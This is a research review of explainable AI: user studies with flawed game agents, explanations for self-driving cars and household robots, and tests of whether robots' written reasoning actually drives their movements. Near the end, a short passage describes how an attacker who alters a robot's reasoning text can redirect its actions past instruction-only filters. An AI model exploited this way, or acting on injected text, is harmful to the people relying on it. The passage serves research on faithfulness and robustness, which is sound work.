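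More varied training reduced the problem but did not remove it. The team trained agents on 10,000 versions of another game, CoinRun. Agents using the same type of algorithm as in Amidar then handled about 80% of new versions, and agents using a different type handled about 90%.

### A flawed teammate in StarCraft II

For its main user study, the Charles River team used the strategy game StarCraft II. Each participant defended a base with two groups of five marines against waves of three enemies, and could either command both groups or hand one to an AI helper. Participants earned points for surviving marines and for the condition of a supply depot, so they did better if they knew when the helper would be useful.

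The researchers deliberately made the helper fail in about a third of the waves. One fault made it stop attacking and walk towards the enemies whenever an enemy was in the bottom left quarter of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. Participants played first alone, then with the helper, and then with the helper again after studying explanations of its past actions. The explanations showed which features of the situation had led to each action and what would have changed it.

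Druce and colleagues report that the explanations improved participants' mental models and their joint performance with the helper. They found no evidence of significant improvement without explanations. Participants became better at deciding when to use the helper. Some also used their own marines to draw enemies out of the bottom left quarter to prevent the fault. To do this, they had to understand a specific condition under which the helper failed, which is much more than trusting it or feeling well informed.

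Many participants had started with badly wrong ideas. Some dismissed the helper as terrible after a few failures. Others explained its behaviour in human terms, saying, for instance, that it was scared of big enemies. Some understood the correct explanations but rejected them because no person would fail that way. The researchers responded with a guided tutorial in which participants read explanations aloud, reflected on what they meant, and compared clear examples of good and bad behaviour.

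The tutorial makes it hard to say how much the explanations would have achieved alone. The planted faults were short rules, which suited explanations that listed a few conditions. Faults that arise in training may not be so simple. Druce and colleagues leave the full results to another publication and state neither the number of participants nor the size of the improvement. Their study demonstrates that explanations can help people work around an agent's failures, but not how often they will.

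### Reward bars, heat maps and after-action review

Oregon State University's team built a simpler game in which an agent controls a tank and must attack an object in one of four areas. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, compared two explanations of its choices. The first, reward bars, comes from the way they built the agent. It predicts how many points each attack will eventually bring, separately for six types of gain and loss, and adds them up:

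value of an action = Σ predicted points of each type

Suppose attacking a tank would earn 60 points for damage to enemies and lose 10 for later damage to friendly forts, while attacking an enemy fort would earn 110 and lose 40. The totals are 50 and 70, so the agent attacks the fort, and the bars show that the fort's extra gain outweighs its extra loss. The bars are faithful to this last step because they show the same numbers the agent compares. They do not show how its neural networks arrived at the 110 or the 40.

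The second explanation was a set of heat maps showing how much each bar depended on each object. To make them, the researchers changed an object's properties, such as its health or whether it was a friend or an enemy, and recorded how much the prediction changed.

The 124 participants were students with no training in AI. They saw the reward bars, the maps, both or neither. At each of 14 decisions, they predicted the agent's choice before seeing it and any explanation. At the end, they described how the agent made decisions. People who saw both explanations gave significantly better descriptions than people who saw neither (p = .005). Across all the groups, there was good evidence that the bars helped (p = .012) and weaker evidence that the maps did (p = .086).

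The bars also revealed a fault that was almost invisible in the agent's behaviour. The agent predicted heavy penalties for harming its own side even when it was about to attack an enemy. It had learned these predictions while making occasional random moves, some of which hit friendly units, but it no longer made such moves. Only eight participants noticed the fault, and all eight had seen the reward bars.

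The accuracy of participants' predictions varied greatly from one decision to the next, and no group improved over the session. At three of the decisions, people with both explanations made the worst predictions and people with neither made the best. At one of these decisions, a participant with no explanations correctly guessed that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health, while some participants with both tried to consider everything they had seen. Participants with both explanations also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined. Explanations can therefore help people describe how an agent works without helping them predict what it will do next.

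Dodge, Anderson and colleagues describe in *From “no clear winner” to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process* how these results changed the project. They first built an agent that plans ahead in StarCraft II by searching a tree of possible future states, and used part of the tree as the explanation. In a small study, 11 people who saw the tree made 48 remarks about the agent's reasoning that drew on the explanation, while 11 people who saw only one step of it made 20. But participants still had to work out how to use the explanation themselves.

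The team therefore adapted the after-action review, a procedure the US Army devised in the 1970s to learn from its operations. Before each stretch of the game under review, the user states what should happen. The user then watches what happens, studies the explanation, says why the agent acted as it did, and suggests what it should have done differently.

The researchers tested the procedure by asking people to look for ten faults that had arisen naturally in the agent's reasoning. Participants who followed the procedure found more of the ten faults than those who did not. They also reported more problems, an average of 13.2 compared with 6.3, and a larger share of their reports were correct. *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI* (Khanna, Dodge and colleagues, 2022) suggests that labelling the problems may have encouraged participants to look beyond single instances of a fault.

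Both groups had the same explanations, so the procedure must have made the difference. The procedure resembles the design in which Buçinca and colleagues made people decide before seeing the AI's suggestion. But no group followed the procedure without explanations, so the experiment does not show how much of the success depended on the explanations. Dodge and colleagues conclude that using explanations is a form of learning, and that researchers should design the lesson as well as the explanation. The guided tutorial in the Charles River study fits this view.

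### Cars that take advice

A team at the University of California, Berkeley, which had started with explanations alone, found that advice raises trust more than explanations do. In *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles*, Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues (2018) trained a network to give reasons for a car's actions, such as slowing down because the light was red. Such explanations tended to mention common objects and miss rarer ones that could matter more, such as construction cones.

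Next, *Grounding Human-to-Vehicle Advice for Self-driving Vehicles* (2019) added advice from a person, such as a warning about a pedestrian ahead. The model then controlled the car more like a human driver, but someone had to give the advice during the journey. *Advisable Learning for Self-driving Vehicles by Internalizing Observation-to-Action Rules* (Kim, Moon and colleagues, 2020) moved the advice into training, as general rules such as "slow down if the road is wet".

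Their model first describes the scene in words, then turns the description into a command such as "slow down", and feeds the command to the part that plans the car's path. The words are therefore an input to the driving rather than a comment added afterwards. With the car's speed as an additional input, the model planned paths that were typically 0.65 metres from the human driver's, compared with 1.35 metres for a similar model that took only four simple commands. Better image processing accounted for part of the improvement.

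The researchers then tried the model in a driving simulator. It failed to stop at red lights in heavy rain and at stop markings on the road, but failed less often when someone told it "the light is red" or "there is a stop sign". Twenty people rated their trust in the system from 1 to 5 after seeing only the car's behaviour, after also seeing its explanations, and after also seeing it drive before and after receiving advice. Explanations raised trust slightly, and seeing the effect of advice raised it significantly more.

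This is thin support for one of the programme's main lessons. The people who saw the car take advice also saw it drive better, and stopping at red lights is itself a reason to trust a car more. The study had no comparison in which the car improved by the same amount without advice, so it cannot separate the effect of being able to correct the car from the effect of safer driving. In practice the two often occur together, and an explanation that shows what the car has missed could help a passenger decide what advice to give.

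### Faithfulness went largely unmeasured

Gunning and Aha list the programme's planned measures: the AI system's accuracy, the explanation's quality against a checklist, the user's satisfaction, mental model and task performance, and whether the user trusts the system when it deserves trust. None of them compares an explanation with what the system computed. The only measure of an explanation's accuracy is a user rating, collected as part of user satisfaction, so it measures plausibility.

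The tests of mental models and performance partly fill this gap, because users had to be right about the system to do well. The StarCraft II study is the best example, because its researchers had planted the faults and knew when the helper would fail. An explanation that gave the wrong conditions would have sent players to the wrong part of the map. But users can sometimes make good predictions without a true explanation, as in the bank example with the guarantor's phone number.

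Predicting a system well is also different from making good decisions with it. Turek reports a study in which radiologists saw example images that explained how an algorithm detected pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. They could predict the algorithm's answer better than they could predict whether the patient had the condition. That could help someone testing the algorithm, but not necessarily the patient.

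David Jensen, a member of the Charles River team, worked on a separate project that tested faithfulness directly. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) collected 46 claims about game-playing agents from 11 papers that had used heat maps as evidence. Only three of the claims had any further experimental support.

The researchers then tested similar claims themselves. They changed the state of the game and had the game redraw the screen, instead of blurring or covering pixels. This avoided the unfamiliar images that make deletion tests hard to interpret.

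One claim was about Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. Heat maps often highlight a gap in the wall, which suggests that the agent has learned to aim at gaps. When the researchers moved the bricks sideways, the highlighting did not move with the gap as expected under this claim, and it depended heavily on the gap's position on the screen.

In Amidar, the heat maps highlighted the on-screen score. The researchers changed the displayed score in four ways, which harmed the agent's play to different degrees, yet the highlighting stayed much the same. The highlighting therefore gave little information about how the agent used the score. Measurements also showed almost no relation between an enemy's distance from the player and how strongly the maps highlighted it, even when the researchers moved the enemies, although the maps had seemed to highlight closer enemies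 more strongly.

Atrey and colleagues conclude that heat maps can suggest hypotheses about an agent but cannot confirm them. They tested only one training method and two games, so the results might be better with other agents. But the tests needed no human participants, and DARPA's teams that worked with simulated games could have required explanations to pass similar tests before showing them to users.

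## What people ask of robots and whether robots' stated reasons drive their actions

A robot tidying a kitchen makes new decisions every few seconds, whereas a refused loan applicant gets an explanation of one finished decision, usually in a letter. People in the room can watch the robot and may notice a mistake themselves, but they may have little time to react before a wrong movement breaks a plate or injures someone. They are often busy with something else, so a long explanation can come too late or distract them.

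A robot can also explain itself without words. *Explainable Embodied Agents Through Social Cues* (Wallkötter, Tulli and colleagues, 2019) reviews 32 papers on robots and virtual characters that reveal their inner workings through social cues, such as gaze and movement. For example, an arm that curves early towards one of two cups shows which cup it will pick up. Researchers in this field want explanations to build trust and help people work with robots. Some also want explanations to help people teach robots, because people who know what a robot has not understood can give it better examples.

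### The questions people have for household robots

Most research on explaining robots concerns "why" questions. In *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025) asked 100 people online what they would want to ask a robot doing housework. Each person watched four or five short videos and read two reports of what a robot had done while its owner was out. They wrote several questions about each and rated from 1 to 5 how important it was that a robot could answer them. The researchers sorted the 1,893 questions into 12 categories.

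Only 9.8% of the questions were why-questions. The largest group, 21.4%, asked for details of what the robot had done, such as which ingredients it put in a salad. Another 12.6% asked what else it could do, and 10.7% asked how well the task had gone. People rated questions about possible problems, such as "What happens if you drop a piece of clothing?", as the most important, with an average of 4.01. Why-questions averaged 3.58, the second-lowest rating, just above questions about the robot's beliefs and feelings. The difference between these two averages, 4.01 and 3.58, was statistically significant, but no category averaged below 3.5, so people did not consider why-questions unimportant.

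Why-questions may have been rated low partly because of the videos. They came from public robot demonstrations, which mostly show robots succeeding, and only a few of the written reports mentioned a failure such as a broken plate. People who had just watched a robot break something might care more about why. Participants also saw a robot do a given task only once, and they rated only the questions they had thought of themselves.

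People's questions also depended on what they already knew. Details accounted for 36% of questions about the written reports but 16% of questions about the videos, where people could see the details. The 76 participants with little experience of robots asked more about what had happened and the state of the house, while the other 24 asked more about possible problems and how the robot made decisions.

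Different questions also require different information. A robot can answer "Which ingredients did you use?" correctly if it has kept a record of its actions. Wachowiak and colleagues warn that a language model without such a record may invent an answer. The answer to "What happens if you drop a piece of clothing?" is a prediction about the robot, so a record of past actions can't fully provide it. Someone can test the prediction by putting the robot in that situation.

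### When people want an explanation, and how much

A robot that explained every movement would soon annoy people. Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025), in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, tested whether surprise predicts when people want an explanation. They showed 33 people from academic institutions a picture of a kitchen and described scenes in which a robot did something unexpected. In one scene, a user asks the robot to load cups into the dishwasher. The robot is closer to the table with the cups, but it goes to the dishwasher first and opens it.

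Participants rated their surprise from 1 to 5 and said whether they wanted an explanation. Each extra point of surprise multiplied the odds of wanting one by 3.30. For example, if half the people at one level of surprise wanted an explanation, about 77% would at the next. The 120 answers came from only 33 people, so they are weaker evidence than answers from 120 people would be. The study also included no ordinary actions for comparison.

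People rated the usefulness of six explanations for each scene:

| What the explanation contained | Average usefulness (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| The circumstances that mattered | 4.38 |
| The same, plus an unnecessary later action | 4.06 |
| An extensive list of the robot's beliefs | 3.88 |
| An extensive list of its intentions | 3.34 |
| Its overall goal | 1.59 |
| A specific action | 1.53 |

In the dishwasher example, a relevant circumstance would be that the robot cannot open the door while holding cups. The user already knows that the overall goal is to load the dishwasher, so repeating it explains nothing. However, the study collected ratings and did not test whether people then understood or predicted the robot better.

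The robots in this study run a program built around beliefs, desires and intentions. The program chooses from a library of plans, each with conditions that must hold before the robot can use it. An explanation can report a condition that the program actually checked, much as MYCIN could print its own rules. Wang and colleagues' method decides when to explain by keeping, for each action, a list of the actions a user would expect next. If the robot's next action is not on the list, the robot explains it and adds it to the list, so it does not explain the same sequence twice.

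*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* found more trust with contrastive explanations than with full ones when participants read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, both controlled by the same kind of program. Among the 104 people in the analysis, median trust in the two systems was 3.5 and 3.67 out of 5 with contrastive explanations, and 3.0 and 3.17 with full ones. Neither kind of explanation produced significantly more trust than no explanation. Trust was lower with full explanations than with none, but that difference could have been due to chance. In two of the six scenarios, however, people who read a full explanation were significantly less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who read none.

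People preferred the contrastive explanation in two scenes, the full one in two, and neither in the remaining two. They rated the two kinds about equally for quality and level of detail. In one scene where they preferred the full version, the contrastive explanation gave the reason the robot had flipped a pancake with a spatula instead of tossing it, but left out that the pancake was ready to turn, which is probably what most people would have wanted to know.

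Explanations need to be shorter still when someone is following a moving robot. In *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots*, Young, Lian and colleagues (2026) tested a four-legged robot that guides people who cannot see. A language model received the positions of nearby objects and produced spoken comments of at most eight words. In two of the three versions, it also received the planned route. Two of the 12 participants were blind or visually impaired, and the other ten were sighted and wore eye masks.

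| Information in the comments | Interval between comments | Average satisfaction (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacles | 3 seconds | 3.30 |
| Obstacles and planned route | 3 seconds | 3.74 |
| Obstacles and planned route, with a longer camera history | 2 seconds | 3.26 |

After correction for multiple comparisons, the only significant difference in satisfaction was between the second and third versions. Those versions differed in both the interval and the camera history, so the experiment cannot show that frequent comments alone made people less satisfied. Trust followed a similar pattern, but its differences were not significant after correction.

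Unlike some sighted participants, the two blind or visually impaired participants did not report being overloaded by the most frequent comments. They also preferred words such as "near" to distances in metres. These findings from two people are only hints for designers, but they show a risk in testing such robots mainly on sighted people wearing masks.

Both also said that the definite tone of the comments made them trust the robot, and one said that it "wasn't guessing". But the system sometimes announced a turn that was not there. Its object detector also missed walls and support beams, and some participants bumped into them. A confident eight-word comment includes no warning that the camera may have missed something, and a blind user may have no quick way to check.

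### An explanation that changes what people teach

Explanations can also help people correct a robot before it makes a mistake. Suppose someone teaches a robot arm to carry a mug across a table by moving the arm through the task several times. The mug stays upright every time, but its distance from a laptop varies. These demonstrations don't show the robot whether the person does not care about the laptop or forgot about it while concentrating on the mug.

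In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) use this variation to decide what the robot should ask. Their program compares how much each feature varies across the demonstrations with how much it varies in simulations where the robot attends to or ignores that feature. It then picks out the features the person probably neglected. The robot names them (for example, "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop") and asks for more demonstrations.

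They tested the request with 12 people and a real robot arm. Each person gave more demonstrations after a request with no guidance, after watching the robot perform the task as it had learned to so far, and after an explanation naming the neglected feature. The researchers added each set to the same original demonstrations and measured how well the robot's learned priorities matched the intended ones. On a scale where the best and worst test movements are 1 point apart, the result improved by 0.021 with the explanation but worsened by 0.018 with no guidance and by 0.016 after people watched the robot.

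The gain is small, but it is in what people did rather than how they felt about the robot. Watching the robot fail was no better than receiving no guidance, perhaps because people still had to work out the cause. The experiment favoured the explanation in two ways. The explanation always named the right feature, which the detection program will not always do. The learning program also gave extra weight to the named feature in the new demonstrations, so the main comparison combines the explanation's effect on people with the effect of this weighting.

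### How a robot writes text and then moves

Many newer robots have no library of plans to read a reason from. A vision-language-action model is a neural network that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements, and some of these models write reasoning text before producing the movements. When told to turn on the stove, the robot-arm model in *DeepThinkVLA* (2025) writes a few sentences about where the stove and its knob are, ending with "Turn the knob on the stove." It then produces the next ten small movements in a single step, carries them out, takes a new image and writes new text.

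This text comes before the movement, so it could be a cause of it. But the model does not pass only the text to the part that chooses the movement. In symbols,

P(text and action) = P(text | image, instruction) × P(action | text, image, instruction)

The last term includes the image and the instruction as well as the text, so the network can learn during training to choose movements directly from the image and ignore the text. For example, a car's text might correctly state that the light is red, while the car brakes because of a red patch in the same camera image and not because of the text.

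Language models that answer questions can also write reasoning that their answers do not depend on. The cause is easier to see in robots, because they receive a continuous stream of images and can base their actions on those images instead of the written reasoning.

### Reasoning that helps and reasoning that is faithful

In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) distinguish functional reasoning, which improves the robot's performance, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the robot chose its action. Reasoning can be functional without being faithful. For instance, training a network to describe road scenes might teach it to notice cyclists, even if the descriptions it writes while driving have no effect on its steering.

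Their formal condition for faithfulness removes the direct route from the image to the action. They divide a driving model's text into a description of the scene, a justification and a manoeuvre, such as "lane keeping" or "turn right". Each part may depend only on the one before it, and the path may depend only on the manoeuvre:

P(action | text, image) = P(action | manoeuvre)

If a researcher replaces "lane keeping" with "turn right", the car must turn right, and nothing in the image may cause it to return to its original path.

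Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong assumption, and a usable car could hardly satisfy it. The manoeuvre comes from a short fixed vocabulary, and the words "turn right" do not show how sharply the road bends, so a safe planner must also use the image. It would be more realistic to require only that the text determine the manoeuvre and the image determine the details. Overwriting the manoeuvre would be a good test of that weaker condition too.

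Foutter and colleagues first examined Alpamayo, a family of driving models from NVIDIA, before and after further training that rewards better driving. An annotator compared the two versions' reasoning in 200 scenes. The training improved side-to-side positioning most reliably in scenes where it also improved the reasoning. But the paths also improved in scenes where the reasoning was equally poor before and after, and in scenes where the annotator preferred the earlier reasoning. The researchers call the link between reasoning and driving inconclusive, which is fair given only 200 scenes divided into several groups. The results do show that better driving does not establish that the reasoning has improved.

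### Five checks and a trained critic

Overwriting text throughout training would be impractical, so Foutter and colleagues use five consistency checks instead. They had Gemini 3.1 Pro label examples as consistent or inconsistent on each check. Four people also labelled a sample of 100, and Gemini's labels matched the majority's in 87% to 95% of cases, depending on the check. They then trained a smaller model, Pinocchio, to give the same verdicts as Gemini, and its balanced accuracy was 87% overall.

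The researchers used the critic to train a driving model on about 100,000 scenes from the United States. They rewarded it for staying close to the human driver's path and for producing text that the critic judged consistent. The table compares this model with three other versions on about 20,000 scenes from Germany: one that only imitated human drivers, one rewarded for path accuracy, and one rewarded for matching an expert's reasoning.

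| | Imitation only | Path accuracy | Expert's reasoning | Critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description fits the scene | 48.0% | 51.7% | 76.9% | 69.2% |
| Justification fits the description | 68.5% | 72.7% | 89.9% | 86.4% |
| Manoeuvre fits the justification | 95.1% | 95.5% | 97.4% | 97.3% |
| Path fits the manoeuvre | 60.1% | 73.6% | 78.3% | 82.5% |
| Path fits the justification | 43.2% | 59.1% | 64.8% | 71.1% |
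| All five | 27.7% | 43.4% | 57.5% | 61.4% |
| Path error (lower is better) | 6.12 | 4.17 | 4.28 | 4.32 |

Compared with training for path accuracy, training with the critic raised the share of responses that passed all five checks by 18 percentage points, but it also increased the path error by about 4%. Training to match an expert's reasoning scored only 4 points lower than training with the critic, and did better on the two checks that involve describing the scene. Gemini judged these results and also provided the labels used to train the critic, so some of the gain may come from learning what Gemini accepts.

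In all four versions, the manoeuvre fitted the justification at least 95% of the time. Most inconsistencies were between the text and the road or the car's path, so a reader who sees only the text would find it coherent and miss most of them.

### Why consistent text can still be unfaithful

Foutter and colleagues prove that a model that meets their formal condition will pass all five checks if the judge is perfect. Consistency is therefore necessary for faithfulness as they define it, but they point out that it is not sufficient. In the red-light example, the description is right, stopping follows from it, and the car stops, so all five checks pass even though the car would have braked whatever the text said. Only changing the text, such as replacing "red" with "green", could reveal this.

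The claim that consistency is necessary also depends on the proof's assumption that whenever one stage produces the next, the two make sense together. Suppose a model mistakes a plastic bag for a child, writes that there is a child in the road, and brakes because of what it wrote. The text fails the first check because it misdescribes the scene, but it faithfully explains why the car braked, and an engineer would learn from it what went wrong. The first check measures whether the text describes the road accurately, which matters for safety but is different from whether it gives the model's actual reason for braking.

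The checks on the path come closer to testing faithfulness. In one scene, researchers used an image generator to add a cyclist to the road. The version trained only for path accuracy wrote that it should slow down but planned to speed up, so its stated decision did not determine its path.

Foutter and colleagues added hazards such as fires, oncoming vehicles and falling cyclists to 66 scenes in this way. They counted how often a model both recognised the hazard in its text and changed its path for that reason. The critic-trained model did so in 7.6% of scenes (about five), compared with 4.6% (about three) for Alpamayo 1.5, the best of the other models. They describe this as a 1.6-fold improvement, but with so few scenes, the low success rate of every model is the more reliable result. People most wanted household robots to be able to answer questions about these kinds of situations, in which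 a driving model's usual reasoning text would be a poor guide to what it would do.

### Replacing the text

A direct way to test whether text affects a robot's movement is to change only the text. Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) did this in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, using DeepThinkVLA's robot-arm model in simulation. Their ten tasks, such as turning on the stove, all take place in the same scene, so the robot needs words as well as the image to know which one to do.

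They corrupted the instruction, the reasoning text or both by swapping the names of objects. "Turn on the stove" might become "turn on the cream cheese box". To supply correct reasoning alongside a corrupted instruction, they ran the model separately on the correct instruction and the current image, kept its text and discarded its movements. They then gave that text to the robot that had the wrong instruction, and repeated this every time the robot was due to write new text. Each combination had 600 attempts:

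| Instruction | Reasoning text | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 97.3% |
| Correct | Wrong objects | 76.5% |
| Wrong objects | Correct | 59.3% |
| Wrong objects | Written from the wrong instruction | 11.5% |

When the robot had the wrong instruction, the correct text raised its success rate by 47.8 percentage points and helped on all ten tasks. That text was the robot's only source for the original goal, so it must have influenced the robot's movements.

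The instruction and the text partly substitute for each other, much as long employment and a guarantor do in the loan model. Corrupting the text lowered the score by 20.8 points when the instruction was correct, but the difference between correct and wrong text was 47.8 points when the instruction was wrong. A test that changed only the text during normal operation would therefore have understated the text's influence. The comparison is approximate because the researchers produced the wrong text differently in the two cases.

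Before the experiment, Trinh and colleagues predicted that correct text would bring the success rate to within 5 to 15 points of normal, but the remaining gap was 38.0 points. The wrong instruction may still have influenced the movements directly, or the two conflicting texts may have interfered with the model's processing. The insertion method also duplicated the markers around the text, which may have affected performance. No condition had an empty text, so the experiment cannot separate the benefit of adding correct text from that of removing wrong text.

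These results show that the text can control the robot, but not that it fully explains why the robot moved. The swap changed only the names of objects. A text might correctly name the stove and still leave out something that determined how the arm approached it.

People can use this influence to correct a robot. Trinh and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with another robot in which rewriting the text based on human feedback raised success on the hardest tasks from 32% to 80%. An attacker who can edit the text could also use it to misdirect the robot. In five recorded attempts at one task, the instruction was correct but the text had been altered to be wrong. The robot failed twice, both times acting on the object named in the altered text. Filters that inspect only a user's instruction would not catch such a change.

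### Right plan, wrong movement

A robot can also write a correct plan and then fail to carry it out. In an example from *Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025), the robot plans to pick up a can of soup, but its arm grasps the cream cheese. On one set of familiar tasks, the text plans were always correct, and most failures came from the movements.

Wu and colleagues call this mismatch a lack of faithfulness, but it can have two causes. The arm may have been moving toward a different goal from the one in the text, in which case the system needs a stronger link between text and movement. Or the arm may have been reaching for the soup and missed. A miss doesn't make the stated reason false, and fixing it requires better control of the arm.

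Their remedy addresses both causes. Each time the robot writes a new step of its plan, the program generates up to ten possible sequences of movements and simulates where each would lead. GPT-4o checks whether each predicted final image matches the written step, and the robot carries out the first sequence that passes. The written step therefore affects the robot's movements even if the original model ignored it.

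The check raised success by 8% on familiar tasks and, on new combinations of tasks, by up to 15% over the comparison methods. When the camera angle and background changed, success was only 45%, though that was more than 17% above the next-best method. The experiments took place in a simulator that could also predict the outcome of each movement accurately. A real robot would need a learned model of its surroundings, which would make mistakes. The method doesn't check whether the plan itself is right, so it also makes the robot carry out wrong plans more reliably.

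### Why text seems to matter less in driving

The strongest claim that reasoning text does not drive a robot's actions comes from *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025), which trained models on driving scenes with and without various kinds of information. Removing the reasoning text changed the quality of the planned paths only slightly, while removing information about the car's motion and route made them much worse. The paper proposes that the text is a by-product of training rather than a cause of the path.

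*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) objects that comparing separately trained models cannot show whether one model's path depends on its reasoning text. The objection is sound because a model trained without reasoning text can learn to plan equally well from the car's speed and route, even if another model, trained with the text, relies on the text. The main problem with testing feature attributions by retraining is similar.

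The difference in tasks probably explains much of the contrast between driving and the robot arm. On most roads, the image, the car's speed and the route leave little doubt about what to do, so the text adds little. In Trinh and colleagues' ten tasks, only words could identify the goal. Earlier runs with the same robot arm provide some direct evidence for this explanation. Corrupting the arm's text lowered success by 19.3 points on those ten tasks, but by only 3.2 to 6.2 points on three other sets of tasks, where the scene or task layout determined more of what the robot had to do.

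Models also differ in how closely their actions follow their reasoning text. Trinh and colleagues cite a test that paired the reasoning text of another robot model, GraspVLA, with an instruction for a different task. GraspVLA completed the task in the text in 94.2% of trials and never completed the instructed task. DeepThinkVLA's model, by contrast, usually succeeded at the instructed task even when its text named the wrong objects.

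Training may account for some of these differences, but the evidence is less clear. *DeepThinkVLA* reports that reasoning text learned only by imitation gave no protection when the researchers changed how the robot's movements worked. Success fell by 32.0 points with the text and 31.6 without it. The study concludes that training must also reward completing the task for the text to become causally linked to success. Yet Foutter and colleagues' driving model failed at least one consistency check in more than half of scenes after training that rewarded accurate paths. Better results after such training could come from better movements alone, so the link needs to be tested, for example by replacing the text as Trinh and colleagues did.

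Researchers have begun to run such tests on driving models. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* changes the meaning of the text and checks whether the path changes to match. It also removes an object from the camera image and checks whether both the text and the path change. *Seeing Is Not Steering* (2026) gives a planner written facts about a scene, such as the state of a traffic light, and compares their effect with that of facts from a different scene. Because a path can improve for reasons unrelated to the text, another control changes the path at the same moments without using any facts. The study finds that the benefit of the facts depends on where and how the planner applies them.
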